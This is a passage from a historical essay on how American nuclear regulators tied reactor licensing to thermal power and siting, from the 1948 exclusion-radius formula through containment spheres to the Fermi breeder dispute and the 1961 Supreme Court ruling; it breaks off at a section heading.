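# Reactor size, siting and the point at which nuclear licensing became stricter

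## Why a reactor's power and its distance from people set the danger

Between the 1940s and the 1970s, the United States made its safety review of nuclear reactors stricter. The evidence an owner had to provide before starting a reactor came to depend on the reactor's power and how many people lived nearby. The first reactors were small and government-owned, and most stood on large, empty sites. By the late 1960s, private utilities were ordering plants many times as powerful and wanted to build them closer to the cities that would use the electricity. Regulators changed their minds several times about which reactors could go ahead on expert judgment and which needed firmer proof. More recently, lawmakers have written rules for artificial intelligence with a similar trigger, the amount of computation used to train a model.

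### What builds up in the core

A power reactor makes heat by fission. A neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, which splits into two lighter nuclei and releases energy along with two or three more neutrons, which split other nuclei. The heat makes steam, which drives a turbine. Engineers give the size of a plant in thermal megawatts (MWt), the heat the reactor makes, or electrical megawatts (MWe), the electricity it delivers. In later plants, the electrical figure is about a third of the thermal one. The thermal figure matters more for safety because it shows how many atoms are splitting each second.

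The two lighter atoms are fission products, and most fission products are radioactive. An ordinary power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb. In *Containing the Atom*, a history of American nuclear regulation, Walker (1992) identifies the principal danger to the public as an accident that releases massive amounts of this radioactive material into air or water.

Every fission releases nearly the same energy, so a reactor that makes twice the heat also makes fission products twice as fast. How much of a given product is in the core at any moment depends on how quickly it decays. After a reactor has run for a time *t* at a steady power *P*, the radioactivity of one product is roughly

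A = yP(1 − e^(−λt))

where *y* is the number of atoms of that product that form per unit of heat, and λ is its decay rate (0.693 divided by the half-life). Iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, has a half-life of eight days. Within about two months the exponential term has all but vanished, decay keeps pace with production, and the stock levels off at a ceiling proportional to power. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and never comes near its ceiling while the fuel is in the reactor. For caesium the formula reduces to about yPλt, so the stock keeps growing with power multiplied by time. In both cases, two reactors that have run equally long hold fission products in proportion to their thermal power.

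The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has regulated American reactors since 1975, uses this relation in its software for estimating doses during an emergency. The software's manual, *RASCAL 4*, lists core contents in curies per thermal megawatt, including 26,700 for iodine-131. A curie is 37 billion decays per second. The software corrects only the products with half-lives above one year for burnup, the heat that each ton of fuel has produced. The amounts of the other products follow power closely enough to need no correction.

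### Heat after shutdown

Operators can stop fission within seconds by inserting control rods, but they cannot stop the fission products from decaying and giving off heat. In a coal plant, nothing makes new heat once the fire is out. The Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a training text for reactor staff, puts decay heat at roughly 7 percent of the earlier power just after shutdown, about 2 percent within the first hour and 1 percent within the first day. After that it falls much more slowly and remains significant for weeks or months.

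Two plants, one producing 600 MWt (about 200 MWe) and the other 3,000 MWt (about 1,000 MWe), show what the percentages mean. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) notes that designs reached 1,000 MWe in the late 1960s, while operating experience was still limited to plants of up to about 200 MWe.

| | 600 MWt reactor | 3,000 MWt reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 in the core | 16 million curies | 80 million curies |
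| Decay heat just after shutdown | 42 MW | 210 MW |
| Decay heat after one hour | 12 MW | 60 MW |
| Decay heat after one day | 6 MW | 30 MW |

After it is switched off, the larger reactor still produces as much heat as a fair-sized power station, enough to boil away more than 90 kilograms of water every second. If pumps stop or a pipe breaks and no fresh water arrives, the core heats up until the fuel melts, as part of it did at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

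Greater power makes cooling a different kind of problem as well as a larger one. The Department of Energy sees little concern about core temperature in low-power reactors that sit in an open pool, where the surrounding water can absorb the heat. A large power reactor produces more heat than can escape through its surfaces unaided, so it needs cooling that keeps working even when everything else has failed.

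### Barriers and distance

Several layers separate the fission products from the public. The ceramic uranium pellets hold most of the solid fission products. Sealed metal tubes around the pellets, called cladding, also hold the gases, according to a reactor-engineering lecture from MIT. The next layer is the cooling system, a thick steel vessel and pipes that carry water under high pressure. The containment, a sealed steel or concrete structure, encloses all of these. The *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, still have a chapter headed "Protection by Multiple Fission Product Barriers".

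In normal operation, the inner layers work extremely well. Multiplying the NRC manual's typical concentration of iodine-131 in the cooling water by its typical mass of water gives about half a curie for a 3,400 MWt plant of the most common type. The core contains some 90 million curies. Filters that continuously clean the water account for part of the difference, but most of the iodine never leaves the fuel.

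One failure can damage several barriers in turn. If fuel loses its cooling, it overheats, its cladding bursts, the pellets melt, and the molten mass may then go through the steel vessel. The containment has to withstand the resulting steam, gas and heat. Counting four barriers therefore overstates the protection if all four depend on the same supply of water.

Distance usually reduces people's exposure to any radioactive material that gets past the barriers. The wind carries escaping gas and dust away in a plume, which spreads sideways and upward as it travels, so people farther away breathe less of it. Some of the dust settles on the way, and the shortest-lived radioactive products decay. But on a calm, clear night a plume may stay narrow and close to the ground for miles, and rain can wash much of it down onto one district.

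Distance also gives people more time to leave before the plume arrives. A wind of two meters per second carries it to a house one mile away in about 13 minutes and to a house ten miles away in a little over two hours. Nobody can organize an evacuation in 13 minutes, but two hours might be enough for scattered farms, though hardly for a city.

Greater distance can partly offset greater power. If the dose fell with the square of the distance, a reactor with five times the fission products would have to stand a little more than twice as far from its neighbors to expose them to the same dose in the same kind of accident. The circle of land around it would cover five times the area. Real plumes don't follow such a simple rule, but a larger reactor does need more distance to keep the dose the same, which is why relying on land for safety became so expensive as reactors grew.

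American rules state radiation dose in rem, a unit that reflects the radiation's biological effect (100 rem equal 1 sievert). Walker and Wellock record that from 1961 the federal limits were an average of 5 rem a year for radiation workers and 0.5 rem a year for members of the public. Those limits governed routine exposure, whereas a dose of several hundred rem within a few hours can kill.

### Chance and consequence

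None of this shows how likely an accident is. The 3,000 MWt reactor in the table holds five times as much iodine as the smaller one, but it may be better built and less prone to fail. The NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), part of a large federal study of reactor risk, considers separately the probability and size of a release, the weather that disperses it, and the number of people in its path. Reactor power limits the size of the release, and siting determines who is in its path. The probability of a release depends on the reactor and its operators.

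The NRC analysts expected a broken cooling pipe to have quite small consequences if emergency cooling, the containment and the systems that strip radioactivity from the air all worked as designed. If one or more of them fail, the same break can lead to a range of outcomes, each with its own probability. Earlier safety reviews mostly did not analyze this range. Reviewers specified backup equipment, set aside the case in which all of it failed, and judged a plant against a "maximum credible accident", the worst one they thought believable.

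Owners offered engineered safeguards, such as sprays, filters and emergency pumps, in place of distance. These protect people only if they work during an accident, whereas ten miles of farmland provides protection without relying on equipment. However, that protection can shrink if a town grows toward the plant.

Operating experience could not soon settle the chances of a serious accident either. Six sizeable power reactors had begun operation in the United States by 1962. Even a hundred reactor-years without a serious accident (ten reactors running for ten years, say) would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only accident rates above about 3 in 100 per reactor per year. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years. As late as 1967, Clifford Beck, a senior federal safety official, told Congress that no one could say "with full certainty" that an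 accident with an escape of fission products would not occur. Walker and Wellock, who quote Beck, also report that experts were confident the safeguards would protect the public in almost any situation. That confidence rested on engineering judgment and small experiments, because there was no long operating record.

### An agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to make these judgments. Congress created it in 1946 to run the nuclear weapons program and gave the government a near-total monopoly on nuclear technology. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. Walker and Wellock, historians at the NRC, stress two motives for the change, the fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union and the wish to show that the atom had a peaceful use. Demand for electricity was a secondary motive.

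The 1954 act left the AEC with its weapons work and added two competing duties, to encourage a commercial nuclear industry and to write the rules that protected the public from its hazards. The agency offered utilities free research and waived fuel charges, and it also judged their applications. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency and was powerful in Congress, kept pressing for faster progress.

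Many at the AEC feared too much regulation more than too little. Willard Libby, one of the five commissioners, warned in 1955 that the benefits of nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". But officials also knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry they were trying to build, so even the promoters had a reason to care about safety. Walker and Wellock conclude that the agency considered development more urgent than safety, but not more important. They also judge that promoting and regulating nuclear power proved incompatible within a single agency, and that combining them slowly eroded the AEC's credibility. Congress eventually abolished the AEC, and the NRC took over regulation in 1975.

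Outside experts also reviewed reactor safety for the AEC. According to the NRC's *ACRS History*, the AEC set up one committee in 1947 to study reactor hazards and another in 1950 to study reactor locations. It found that their work overlapped and merged them in 1953 into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which gained its own legal standing in 1957. The American Nuclear Society reports that the physicist Edward Teller described the hazards committee, which he chaired, as "about as popular—and as necessary—as a traffic cop". The ACRS's members were part-time consultants who reviewed each application separately from the AEC's staff. They could only advise the commissioners, who made the decision.

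The AEC licensed plants in two steps. A utility first applied for a construction permit. It had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at the chosen site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public", but it did not need a finished design. Once the plant was built, the AEC checked whether it fully met the safety requirements, and only then issued an operating license, which allowed the owner to load fuel and start up. Engineers were supposed to resolve any questions left open by the first review between the two approvals.

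Engineers did not yet know how years of radiation would affect reactor materials, how long steel would last under stress in a reactor, or how water would react with uranium and other metals in the core. Because there were several competing designs and little experience with any of them, the AEC could not write general standards and judged each case separately. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the ACRS, told the Joint Committee in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

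Walker and Wellock write that AEC officials knew it was disputable to let construction begin before settling the safety questions, but saw no alternative if nuclear power was to develop quickly. Settling those questions later also made a refusal more expensive with every month of building, because by the second review the owner had spent most of the money and would have had to write off a finished plant.

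Engineers could learn how reactors behave only by building and running them, but a failure would do more harm if the reactor was more powerful or more people lived downwind. Regulators therefore had to decide how large a reactor could be, and how close to a town, before its owner had to show in advance that it was safe rather than find out by running it.

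## The distance formula of 1948 and the steel sphere at West Milton

The AEC's Reactor Safeguard Committee, which Edward Teller chaired from 1947, had to make the first of these decisions. It examined each government reactor and advised the commissioners on its dangers. The early ones had no containment, so the committee looked mainly at how much radioactive material a reactor would hold and who lived nearby.

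### A reactor too large for Chicago

The committee reviewed two experimental reactors for the same place, the Argonne National Laboratory's site in DuPage County, southwest of Chicago. One would run at 1,000 kilowatts of heat (1 MWt). The other, known as the high flux pile, would run at 30,000 kilowatts and expose materials to intense neutron radiation. ("Pile" was the early word for a reactor.)

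Teller's report on the larger reactor, dated February 10, 1948, is an appendix to the *Supplementary Report to Reactor Safeguard Committee*, which Stuart McLain's steering committee for the reactor wrote about two years later. Teller and his colleagues thought a runaway was less of a danger in the larger reactor than in the smaller one, because the chain reaction would respond more slowly to a mistake and a runaway could not release as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. But the larger reactor would hold about 30 times the fission products. An hour after shutdown, its core would contain some 35 million curies, including about 9 million in gases that could escape if the cooling water drained away and the fuel melted.

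The committee accepted that good design and careful operation could make such a release very unlikely, but it still opposed the site because a release, "no matter how improbable", would endanger the whole Chicago area. The prevailing winds blew from the site toward the city. The members also suggested that the designers look for ways to confine the gases, wherever the reactor was built.

The designers responded with evidence from a test at Argonne. Engineers put a dummy fuel assembly in a column of water and heated it electrically at about ten times the decay heat they expected within seconds of shutdown. Boiling alone carried the heat away for 20 minutes without damage. The fuel would not melt as long as water covered it. The committee received the designers' calculations in September 1948 but did not act on their recommendations, because it had already decided that 30,000 kilowatts was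 unsafe at the DuPage site.

The AEC built the reactor near Arco, Idaho, as the Materials Testing Reactor. Only a few hundred people lived within 25 miles, and the designers thought they could all leave temporarily without much difficulty. The new evidence led the designers to improve the reactor by adding backup water supplies, but the AEC still did not build it at the site near Chicago.

### The square-root rule

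By 1948 the committee had also worked out a rule of thumb for the exclusion area, the land around a reactor that its owner controls and where people normally do not live:

R = 0.01 × √P

where *R* is the radius in miles and *P* is the thermal power in kilowatts. The committee assumed the worst accident it could imagine in a reactor without containment, with half of the fission products escaping in a cloud. It allowed for the weather and for the time people would need to leave. On those assumptions, a person at the boundary would receive 300 roentgens over the whole body. (The roentgen is an older unit. For gamma rays, one roentgen gives a dose of roughly one rem.)

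A reconstruction from these assumptions shows why a square root is plausible. The amount of material released is proportional to the reactor's power. If the cloud's cross-section grows with the square of the distance it has traveled, the dose *D* is roughly

D = kP / R²

Setting *D* at 300 roentgens and solving for *R* gives R = √(kP/300), which is a constant times the square root of power. The committee's constant of 0.01 corresponds to a *k* of 0.03.

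| Thermal power | Exclusion radius | Area of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MWt (the smaller Argonne proposal) | 0.3 mile | 0.3 square mile |
| 10 MWt | 1 mile | 3 square miles |
| 30 MWt (the high flux pile) | 1.7 miles | 9 square miles |
| 250 MWt (about 60 MWe) | 5 miles | 79 square miles |
| 3,000 MWt (about 1,000 MWe) | 17 miles | 940 square miles |

The area comes to about 200 acres for every thermal megawatt.

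The rule assumed an enormous release, half of a core's fission products, but its dose limit was much less cautious, because 300 roentgens in a short time can kill. With a limit of 25 rem, the whole-body figure that the AEC later used for siting, the same inverse-square reasoning would put the boundary of a 3,000 MWt plant about 60 miles away.

The committee called the land beyond the exclusion area the hazard area, a "region of real but considerably smaller hazard". People could live there, but the committee did not want it to contain a large town or an important industrial center. It gave no formula for the outer edge, which depended on the reactor's type and power and on winds, hills, water and earthquakes. The edge might therefore lie farther out in one direction than in another.

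Inside the exclusion radius, the committee planned as if the accident would happen, but in the hazard area it relied partly on the accident being unlikely. The hazard area helps explain the Chicago decision. The formula gives the high flux pile an exclusion radius of only 1.7 miles, which a government laboratory might have provided, but a city of more than three million people would still have been downwind.

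### Land that utilities could not afford

The government could find empty land on this scale. It had chosen Hanford in Washington State and Savannah River in South Carolina for its large reactors partly because they were isolated. According to the Idaho National Laboratory's own history, the committee advised the AEC to build experimental reactors at a remote location rather than at any existing laboratory.

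Private utilities were in a different position. By the mid-1950s, companies were planning plants of 60 MWe and more, and the formula gives a 60 MWe plant a circle of about 50,000 acres. The 17-mile radius is a later illustration for a 1,000 MWe plant, a size nobody was ordering in 1948. That circle covers about 600,000 acres, a little less than the land area of Rhode Island. At $100 an acre, the owner would spend $60 million on land before construction began, and would then have to move everyone out.

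Even free land would not have solved the problem, because power lines cost money and utilities wanted to build as close as possible to the cities they served. Nuclear power also had to compete with coal plants, which needed no exclusion zone. In *Determination of Reactor Exclusion Radii*, a letter to the AEC's chairman, McCullough (1958) wrote that the industry was putting containment vessels around power reactors because adequate exclusion distances "are not feasible".

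### The sphere

What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Development History* describes four early AEC reactor projects, three in Idaho and one at West Milton, New York, north of Schenectady. General Electric ran the West Milton project. The reactor, cooled by liquid sodium, was a land-based prototype of the power plant for the submarine Seawolf.

The government owned 3,900 acres at West Milton, 25 to 30 miles from Schenectady, Troy and Albany. Even if that land had been a perfect circle with the reactor at its center, its radius would have been only 1.4 miles, enough under the formula for an uncontained reactor of about 19 MWt. General Electric's designers enclosed the reactor in a steel sphere 225 feet across rather than rely on the land. The sphere was as tall as an 18-story building and had inch-thick plates and more than five miles of welding, according to the caption of a publicity photograph,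 General Electric's *With its 3850 tons of steel in place, the huge sphere* (1953).

A sphere suits this job because pressure inside it stretches the wall equally in every direction. The stress in the steel is

stress = pr / 2t

where *p* is the pressure inside above that of the outside air, *r* is the radius and *t* is the thickness of the wall. At West Milton, a pressure of 10 pounds per square inch would have produced a stress of about 6,750 pounds per square inch, well within the strength of structural steel. The great size helped to keep the pressure down. In a sphere with half the radius, the same quantity of hot gas would exert about eight times the pressure, and the wall would have to be four times as thick. The total weight of steel would be about the same, but thick plates are harder to weld soundly.

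The sphere could replace miles of land because the dose to neighbors depends on how much radioactive material gets out, and the formula had assumed that half of it would. In the reconstruction above, the radius falls with the square root of the fraction released. If a containment let out a hundredth of the amount the committee had assumed, a five-mile radius would shrink to half a mile. If it let out a ten-thousandth of that amount, the radius would be less than 300 feet. But the protection now depended on the leak rate, and an open valve or a split seam could bring back much of the original five miles. A reactor in a sphere also still needed some land around it, because an inch of steel stops few of the gamma rays from gases trapped inside.

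The prototype began operating in 1955. According to an advertisement in the General Electric Review (1955), America's first commercial generation of electricity by nuclear energy took place at West Milton on July 18 of that year.

Other designers soon followed General Electric. Argonne enclosed a research reactor near Chicago in a gastight concrete building. Westinghouse made containment a major part of its design for Shippingport, the first full-scale nuclear power station in the United States, which started up in December 1957 and delivered about 60 MWe. Shippingport stood in a fairly densely populated area about 25 miles from Pittsburgh. Without containment, it would have needed roughly five miles of empty land in every direction under the 1948 formula. After these projects, American designers included containment in every power reactor except some gas-cooled reactors and a few experimental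 ones at remote sites.

### The case for a gastight building

Three members of the ACRS, McCullough, Mills and Teller, explained the reasoning in August 1955 at a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The United Nations scheduled their paper, *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, in a session on reactor safety and the location of power reactors. They agreed that a remote site was the simplest way to protect the public, but thought it was often unsatisfactory because a power reactor nearly always had to be reasonably close to the people who used its electricity.

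They began their argument for containment by explaining that a reactor explosion would be weak. A runaway reactor could reach extremely high power in less than a second. But even in a very fast reactor with highly enriched fuel, they expected parts to fly apart at only a few meters per second, about as violently as in a car crash. For many reactors, they saw little reason to expect much damage outside the heavy radiation shield around the core. A gastight building could therefore survive the accident and hold the fission products while they decayed. Operators could later clean the remaining gas and release it from a tall stack.

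Chemical reactions were the weak point in this argument. If molten uranium mixed thoroughly with water, they could react and release far more energy than the runaway that had melted the fuel. Nobody yet knew how fast that reaction would go. McCullough and colleagues concluded that an ordinary sealed building would not be enough for some reactors, and that the building itself would have to be a pressure vessel.

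They illustrated what the building had to hold with a reactor of 250 MWt, about the size of Shippingport's. A day after shutdown, it would contain around 300 million curies, as much radioactivity as 300 tons of radium. A year's operation would produce about 100 kilograms of fission products. Spread evenly, that would be enough to contaminate a layer of air one kilometer deep and 1,000 kilometers on each side up to the limit for daily exposure. Even if nobody died in an accident, the authorities might have to evacuate a large city or abandon a major source of water.

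The case for building closer to cities therefore rested on confidence that the containment would hold, since the possible harm if it failed was as large as before. McCullough and colleagues also drew a moral distinction between people who worked at a reactor and accepted its risks, and neighbors who had no part in it. They considered it mandatory to protect the neighbors. They thought that until engineers had really safe designs, operators should be as cautious after ten years without trouble as on the first day.

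### Hickenlooper's question and Libby's reply

In February 1956, Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that a growing private industry would want sites near cities. He expected containment to replace isolation, or at least to supplement it. Bourke Hickenlooper, a Republican senator from Iowa who sat on the Joint Committee, missed the hearing but, by coincidence, wrote to the ACRS the same day. He asked whether Shippingport and other commercial reactors near towns would endanger people nearby, and whether it might be wiser to keep reactors isolated.

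Commissioner Willard Libby, rather than the ACRS, replied a month later. He wrote that there was no "absolutely safe nuclear reactor", just as there was no absolutely safe chemical plant or oil refinery. A remote possibility of danger always remained, so a thinly populated site was preferable for safety. But the AEC also had to consider the needs of a growing industry.

Libby then explained that the AEC checked that the designers had taken "all reasonable precautions" against an accident. As a "second line of defense", it considered the site and the containment together. The AEC could approve a reactor close to a densely populated area if the containment would keep any significant amount of radioactive material from escaping, but a reactor with less protective containment would need more isolation. Libby expected power reactors like Shippingport to rely more on containment, though always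 with a "reasonable distance" between them and major cities.

Libby acknowledged that some risk would remain, but the comparison with a refinery was weak, because a refinery fire can kill people nearby but does not usually make a large city uninhabitable. Seven months earlier, the chairman of the ACRS and two other members had argued in Geneva that radioactive poisons were so much more potent than chemical ones that they posed a new kind of problem.

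In his reply, Libby also treated steel and distance as more interchangeable than they were. McCullough was more careful in the 1958 letter. Distance did not ensure complete safety, but it lowered the danger at the boundary and gave people time to move. Designers could also reduce the risk by making a containment vessel four times as strong as the expected pressure required, lining it with concrete to stop flying debris, and choosing core metals that would not react violently. But these measures were "not strictly equivalent to exclusion distance". Whether a containment could survive the melting of a very large core became a serious dispute in the 1960s.

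The AEC had no written standard for how much distance a given containment could replace. By 1959 its staff was proposing exclusion distances of less than a mile even for larger reactors, but until then "reasonable" meant whatever engineers judged acceptable at a particular site. In the months after Libby's letter, the AEC approved construction of private plants near Chicago, New York and Detroit, all with containment. The design for Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, had a second containment around the first.

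## The Fermi reactor near Detroit and the 1957 law on outside review

The AEC's advisers and its commissioners disagreed about what was acceptable at the plant near Detroit. The Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison's president, Walker Cisler, owned the plant and named it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The dispute lasted five years, reached the Supreme Court, and led Congress to write the ACRS's review into law.

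### A breeder on Lake Erie

Fermi was a fast breeder reactor. Fission releases neutrons at about 10,000 miles per second. In most reactors, water or another material slows them to about one mile per second, a speed at which they split uranium-235 much more readily. Fermi had no such material, so it needed enriched fuel in a compact core. A blanket of uranium-238 surrounded the core. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, another reactor fuel. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the reactor would make about 1.2 times as much fuel as it used.

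Liquid sodium cooled the core. It carries heat very well and stays liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, but it can burn in air and explode on contact with water. The designers put a second loop of sodium between the radioactive sodium and the steam generators, so that a leak in the generators would cause a chemical fire without spreading radioactivity.

*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes the site as 900 acres of farming country at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. Monroe, a city of 20,000, was seven miles away, and Detroit and Toledo were each about 30. The design allowed for up to 430 MWt, according to *Fermi*, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page on the closed plant. The 1948 formula required 6.6 miles of empty land in every direction around an uncontained reactor of that power, almost the distance to Monroe. If the 900 acres had formed a circle around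 the reactor, they would have extended only 0.7 miles from it.

The containment, a steel building, had to make up the difference. It could withstand an explosion of 1,000 pounds of TNT, more than any expert who later testified thought likely. But in March 1956, a physicist working for the company had calculated that one hypothetical accident would release total energy equal to five tons of TNT. Only part of that energy would have hit the building as a blast, and nobody yet knew how much.

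This uncertainty was greater for a fast reactor than for a water-cooled one. If the water boils out of a water-cooled reactor, the chain reaction dies down because nothing slows the neutrons. In a fast reactor, melting fuel can run together into a denser mass and restart the chain reaction with more force.

A recent accident at EBR-I, a small government breeder in Idaho, also needed explaining. A reactor is easier to control if fission slows down as the core gets hotter, but under some conditions fission in EBR-I sped up. In November 1955, scientists there cut the coolant flow and raised the power to study this behavior. Because of a misunderstanding, the operator used a slow motor to drive in the control rods at the end of the test. The chief scientist noticed and hit the fast shutdown, but the whole event took only two seconds and part of the core melted. Later analysis suggested that the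 heat had bent the fuel rods, which increased the rate of fission.

### The committee's letter

The ACRS met the company's experts on June 3, 1956, and sent its advice to the AEC three days later. The members had no facts or calculations to show that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach. But they found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could run there without danger to the public. They also doubted that research would answer the question by 1959 or 1960, when the company hoped to start the plant.

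The committee asked for proof that EBR-I's dangerous response to heat could not occur in Fermi. It wanted experiments on what a melting core would do and whether the containment would survive. It also urged faster work on EBR-II, a larger, 15 MWe government breeder, because no other similar reactor would provide operating experience before Fermi started. If the experiments did not give enough assurance about the containment, the committee wanted the AEC to turn EBR-II into a true prototype of Fermi.

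All the members endorsed the letter, but they differed over whether the experiments would be enough. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard engineer who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, estimated his own confidence at about 95 percent and some colleagues' confidence at as low as 50 percent. The most cautious members wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed.

Although Brooks was one of the optimists, he wrote the best argument for a prototype. He expected experiments and theory to answer the questions engineers already knew to ask. But he thought such a new technology was likely to bring "serious surprises which were not anticipated by the designers", and that many could come from "matters of apparently trivial detail". These would appear only in a complete, working machine. He admitted that this was true of every industrial reactor project, so it was probably unfair to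 single out this one.

### The permit

The AEC's staff agreed that nobody could yet give assurance that Fermi would be safe to operate. They recommended a construction permit anyway, because they thought the company and the AEC could solve the problems before the reactor started. In July the company had promised to run many of the tests the ACRS wanted. The staff acknowledged that the step up from EBR-I to Fermi was "of unprecedented magnitude".

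In early August the commissioners voted three to one for the permit; the fifth, John von Neumann, was absent through illness. Harold Vance, who voted in favor, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily allow construction before it was satisfied about safety. But he thought that waiting might delay an important program and that the chances of solving the problems were very good. At his urging, the AEC stressed that the permit was "conditional" and that the company still had to prove the reactor safe before running it.

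Thomas Murray voted against the permit after McCullough, the ACRS's chairman, told him he had not changed his views since the June letter. But a week later McCullough wrote to his fellow members that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice, since it clearly meant to require the experiments. The committee had considered whether the reactor could run safely, while the commissioners were deciding whether the company could start building at its own financial risk. Walker and Wellock judge that the AEC's wish for an advanced plant to show off its program outweighed the committee's reservations.

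The AEC further damaged its reputation by keeping the letter secret. On June 28, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the groundbreaking on August 8, although his agency had not yet decided on the permit. The next day Murray, arguing for more research money, read the ACRS's conclusions to the same subcommittee. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, asked for the whole letter. The AEC offered it only in confidence, and Anderson's staff sent it back. The AEC also refused to give Michigan's governor a copy.

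Officials argued that advisers would be less frank if outsiders could read their reports. They could no longer defend that argument after the commissioners learned in October that Harold Price, the head of the licensing staff, had given the company a copy of the advisers' letter in June. The company had been using the letter to improve its application while the AEC withheld it from the governor of the state. The AEC then released the letter and admitted its mistake.

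### The unions' challenge

On August 31, 1956, three labor unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. Their motives were partly political. Anderson had suggested the challenge to Walter Reuther, the head of the auto workers' union, and the unions wanted the government rather than private utilities to build the first power reactors. But they supported nuclear power, and they based their safety argument on the views of the AEC's own advisers.

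The AEC agreed to a hearing, its first on the safety of a nuclear plant, but let construction continue. From January to August 1957, seventeen witnesses gave nearly 4,400 pages of testimony. The unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, asked four ACRS members whether they still stood by the 1956 letter. All four did, although they said more information had since become available.

The AEC's actions also made the hearing less fair. Price warned the agency's consultants that they might break conflict-of-interest laws by testifying voluntarily. The AEC narrowed the warning in late January, after the hearing had begun, but no nuclear expert volunteered to testify for the unions. Halfway through the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million worth of research and training. Sigal called the agency's double role "an invitation to schizophrenia".

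The most useful technical exchange was about how much engineers could learn by first running the reactor at low power. The physicist Hans Bethe, a consultant to the company, proposed varying the power slightly and measuring how the reactor responded. He testified that tests at 50 to 100 MWt would give warning if the reactor was going to become unstable at 300 MWt. Manson Benedict, one of the more cautious ACRS members, agreed that such tests could find the limits of stable operation, but he wanted engineers to identify the cause of EBR-I's instability before running them on Fermi.

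The commissioners upheld the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959. They reasoned that building the plant would help remove the doubts, because engineers would learn more as they completed the design.

### Public reports and compulsory hearings

By then Congress had changed the procedure. Anderson had ordered a study of the AEC's licensing, and in March 1957 he introduced a bill with three main requirements:

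- The ACRS, now a body established by law, would review every application for a power or testing reactor.
- The AEC would publish the committee's reports.
- The AEC would hold a public hearing on every such application, even if nobody objected.

AEC officials opposed all three. They expected public reports to be less candid and compulsory hearings to cause delay without improving safety. In December 1956 they had tried to head off the bill by agreeing to publish a notice and a staff analysis before granting a permit, and to hold a hearing if somebody asked. They used this procedure on the day they adopted it, for a small Westinghouse test reactor and an industrial research reactor. The ACRS had not reviewed either reactor, but Price promised that it would do so before they ran.

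Anderson got his bill passed by attaching it to the Price-Anderson Act, which insured the industry against the cost of a large accident. The AEC wanted the insurance too much to fight the amendments, and President Eisenhower signed the act in September 1957. Representative Chet Holifield had proposed a stronger amendment that would have forbidden the AEC to license any reactor the ACRS opposed, but the House overwhelmingly rejected it.

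The commissioners could therefore still overrule their advisers, but they now had to do so publicly. That fall, the committee reviewed a 60 MWt test reactor that the government's aeronautics agency planned to build three miles from Sandusky, Ohio. The committee reluctantly accepted the site but suggested a less populated one would have been better. The AEC could have kept these reservations private under the old procedure.

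### Safe enough to build or safe enough to run

The unions took their case to a federal appeals court, which ruled two to one in June 1960 that the permit was illegal. The majority held that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation. It also held that a reactor near so many people needed "compelling reasons". The dissenting judge, Warren Burger, thought the AEC had to proceed step by step in such an uncertain field, and that his colleagues were taking over a decision that belonged to the agency.

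A year later the Supreme Court reversed the ruling by seven votes to two. Both sides agreed that the AEC needed some finding on safety before construction, but they disagreed about how firm it had to be. A construction permit required "reasonable assurance" only about a reactor "of the general type proposed", whereas an operating license required that assurance for the final design. The AEC openly stated that it would demand more certainty at the second stage.

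Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, found that Congress had intended two steps and that the regulation was a sensible way to carry them out, because reactor technology was changing quickly and engineers might solve a problem during construction. He added that the Joint Committee had watched the AEC follow this procedure for years without changing the law. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the demand for "compelling reasons" and declined to assume that the AEC would abuse its power when it later considered an operating license.

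The argument from Congress's silence was weak. Before the ruling, Anderson had told the government's lawyer, Archibald Cox, that committee members had held back their criticism only because the case was in court. The two-step procedure seems to have had more support. In his reply, Cox recalled the committee's staff director telling him that Congress would have to authorize two steps if the AEC lost.

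Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*. The statute's only requirement for a safety finding was in a section on license applications, and it treated a construction permit as a license for most purposes. So Douglas concluded that the AEC had to make the finding before construction. He also worried that once a company had spent millions, the "momentum" would be "on the side of the applicant", and no agency would want to be "the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

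The commissioners had already called this fear "quite absurd", because the company knew that it might never receive an operating license. That made a refusal fair to the company, but it did not show that officials would really refuse a plant with an estimated cost of $43 million. A court could not easily correct them if they were too lenient. Cox told Anderson that the law gave judges no power to second-guess the AEC on safety, so the agency could make mistakes "which no one else can correct".

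In August 1962, Congress relaxed the 1957 law. The AEC had been holding compulsory hearings before both construction and operation, many of them with no opponent present. The new law still required a hearing before construction, but required one before operation only if an affected person asked for it. It also let three-member boards, each with two technical experts, conduct the hearings. The ACRS still reviewed both applications. Together with the Supreme Court's ruling, the change meant that the AEC had to hold a public hearing before construction, when it knew least about a plant, but could make its final safety judgment without one.

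### Raising the power in steps

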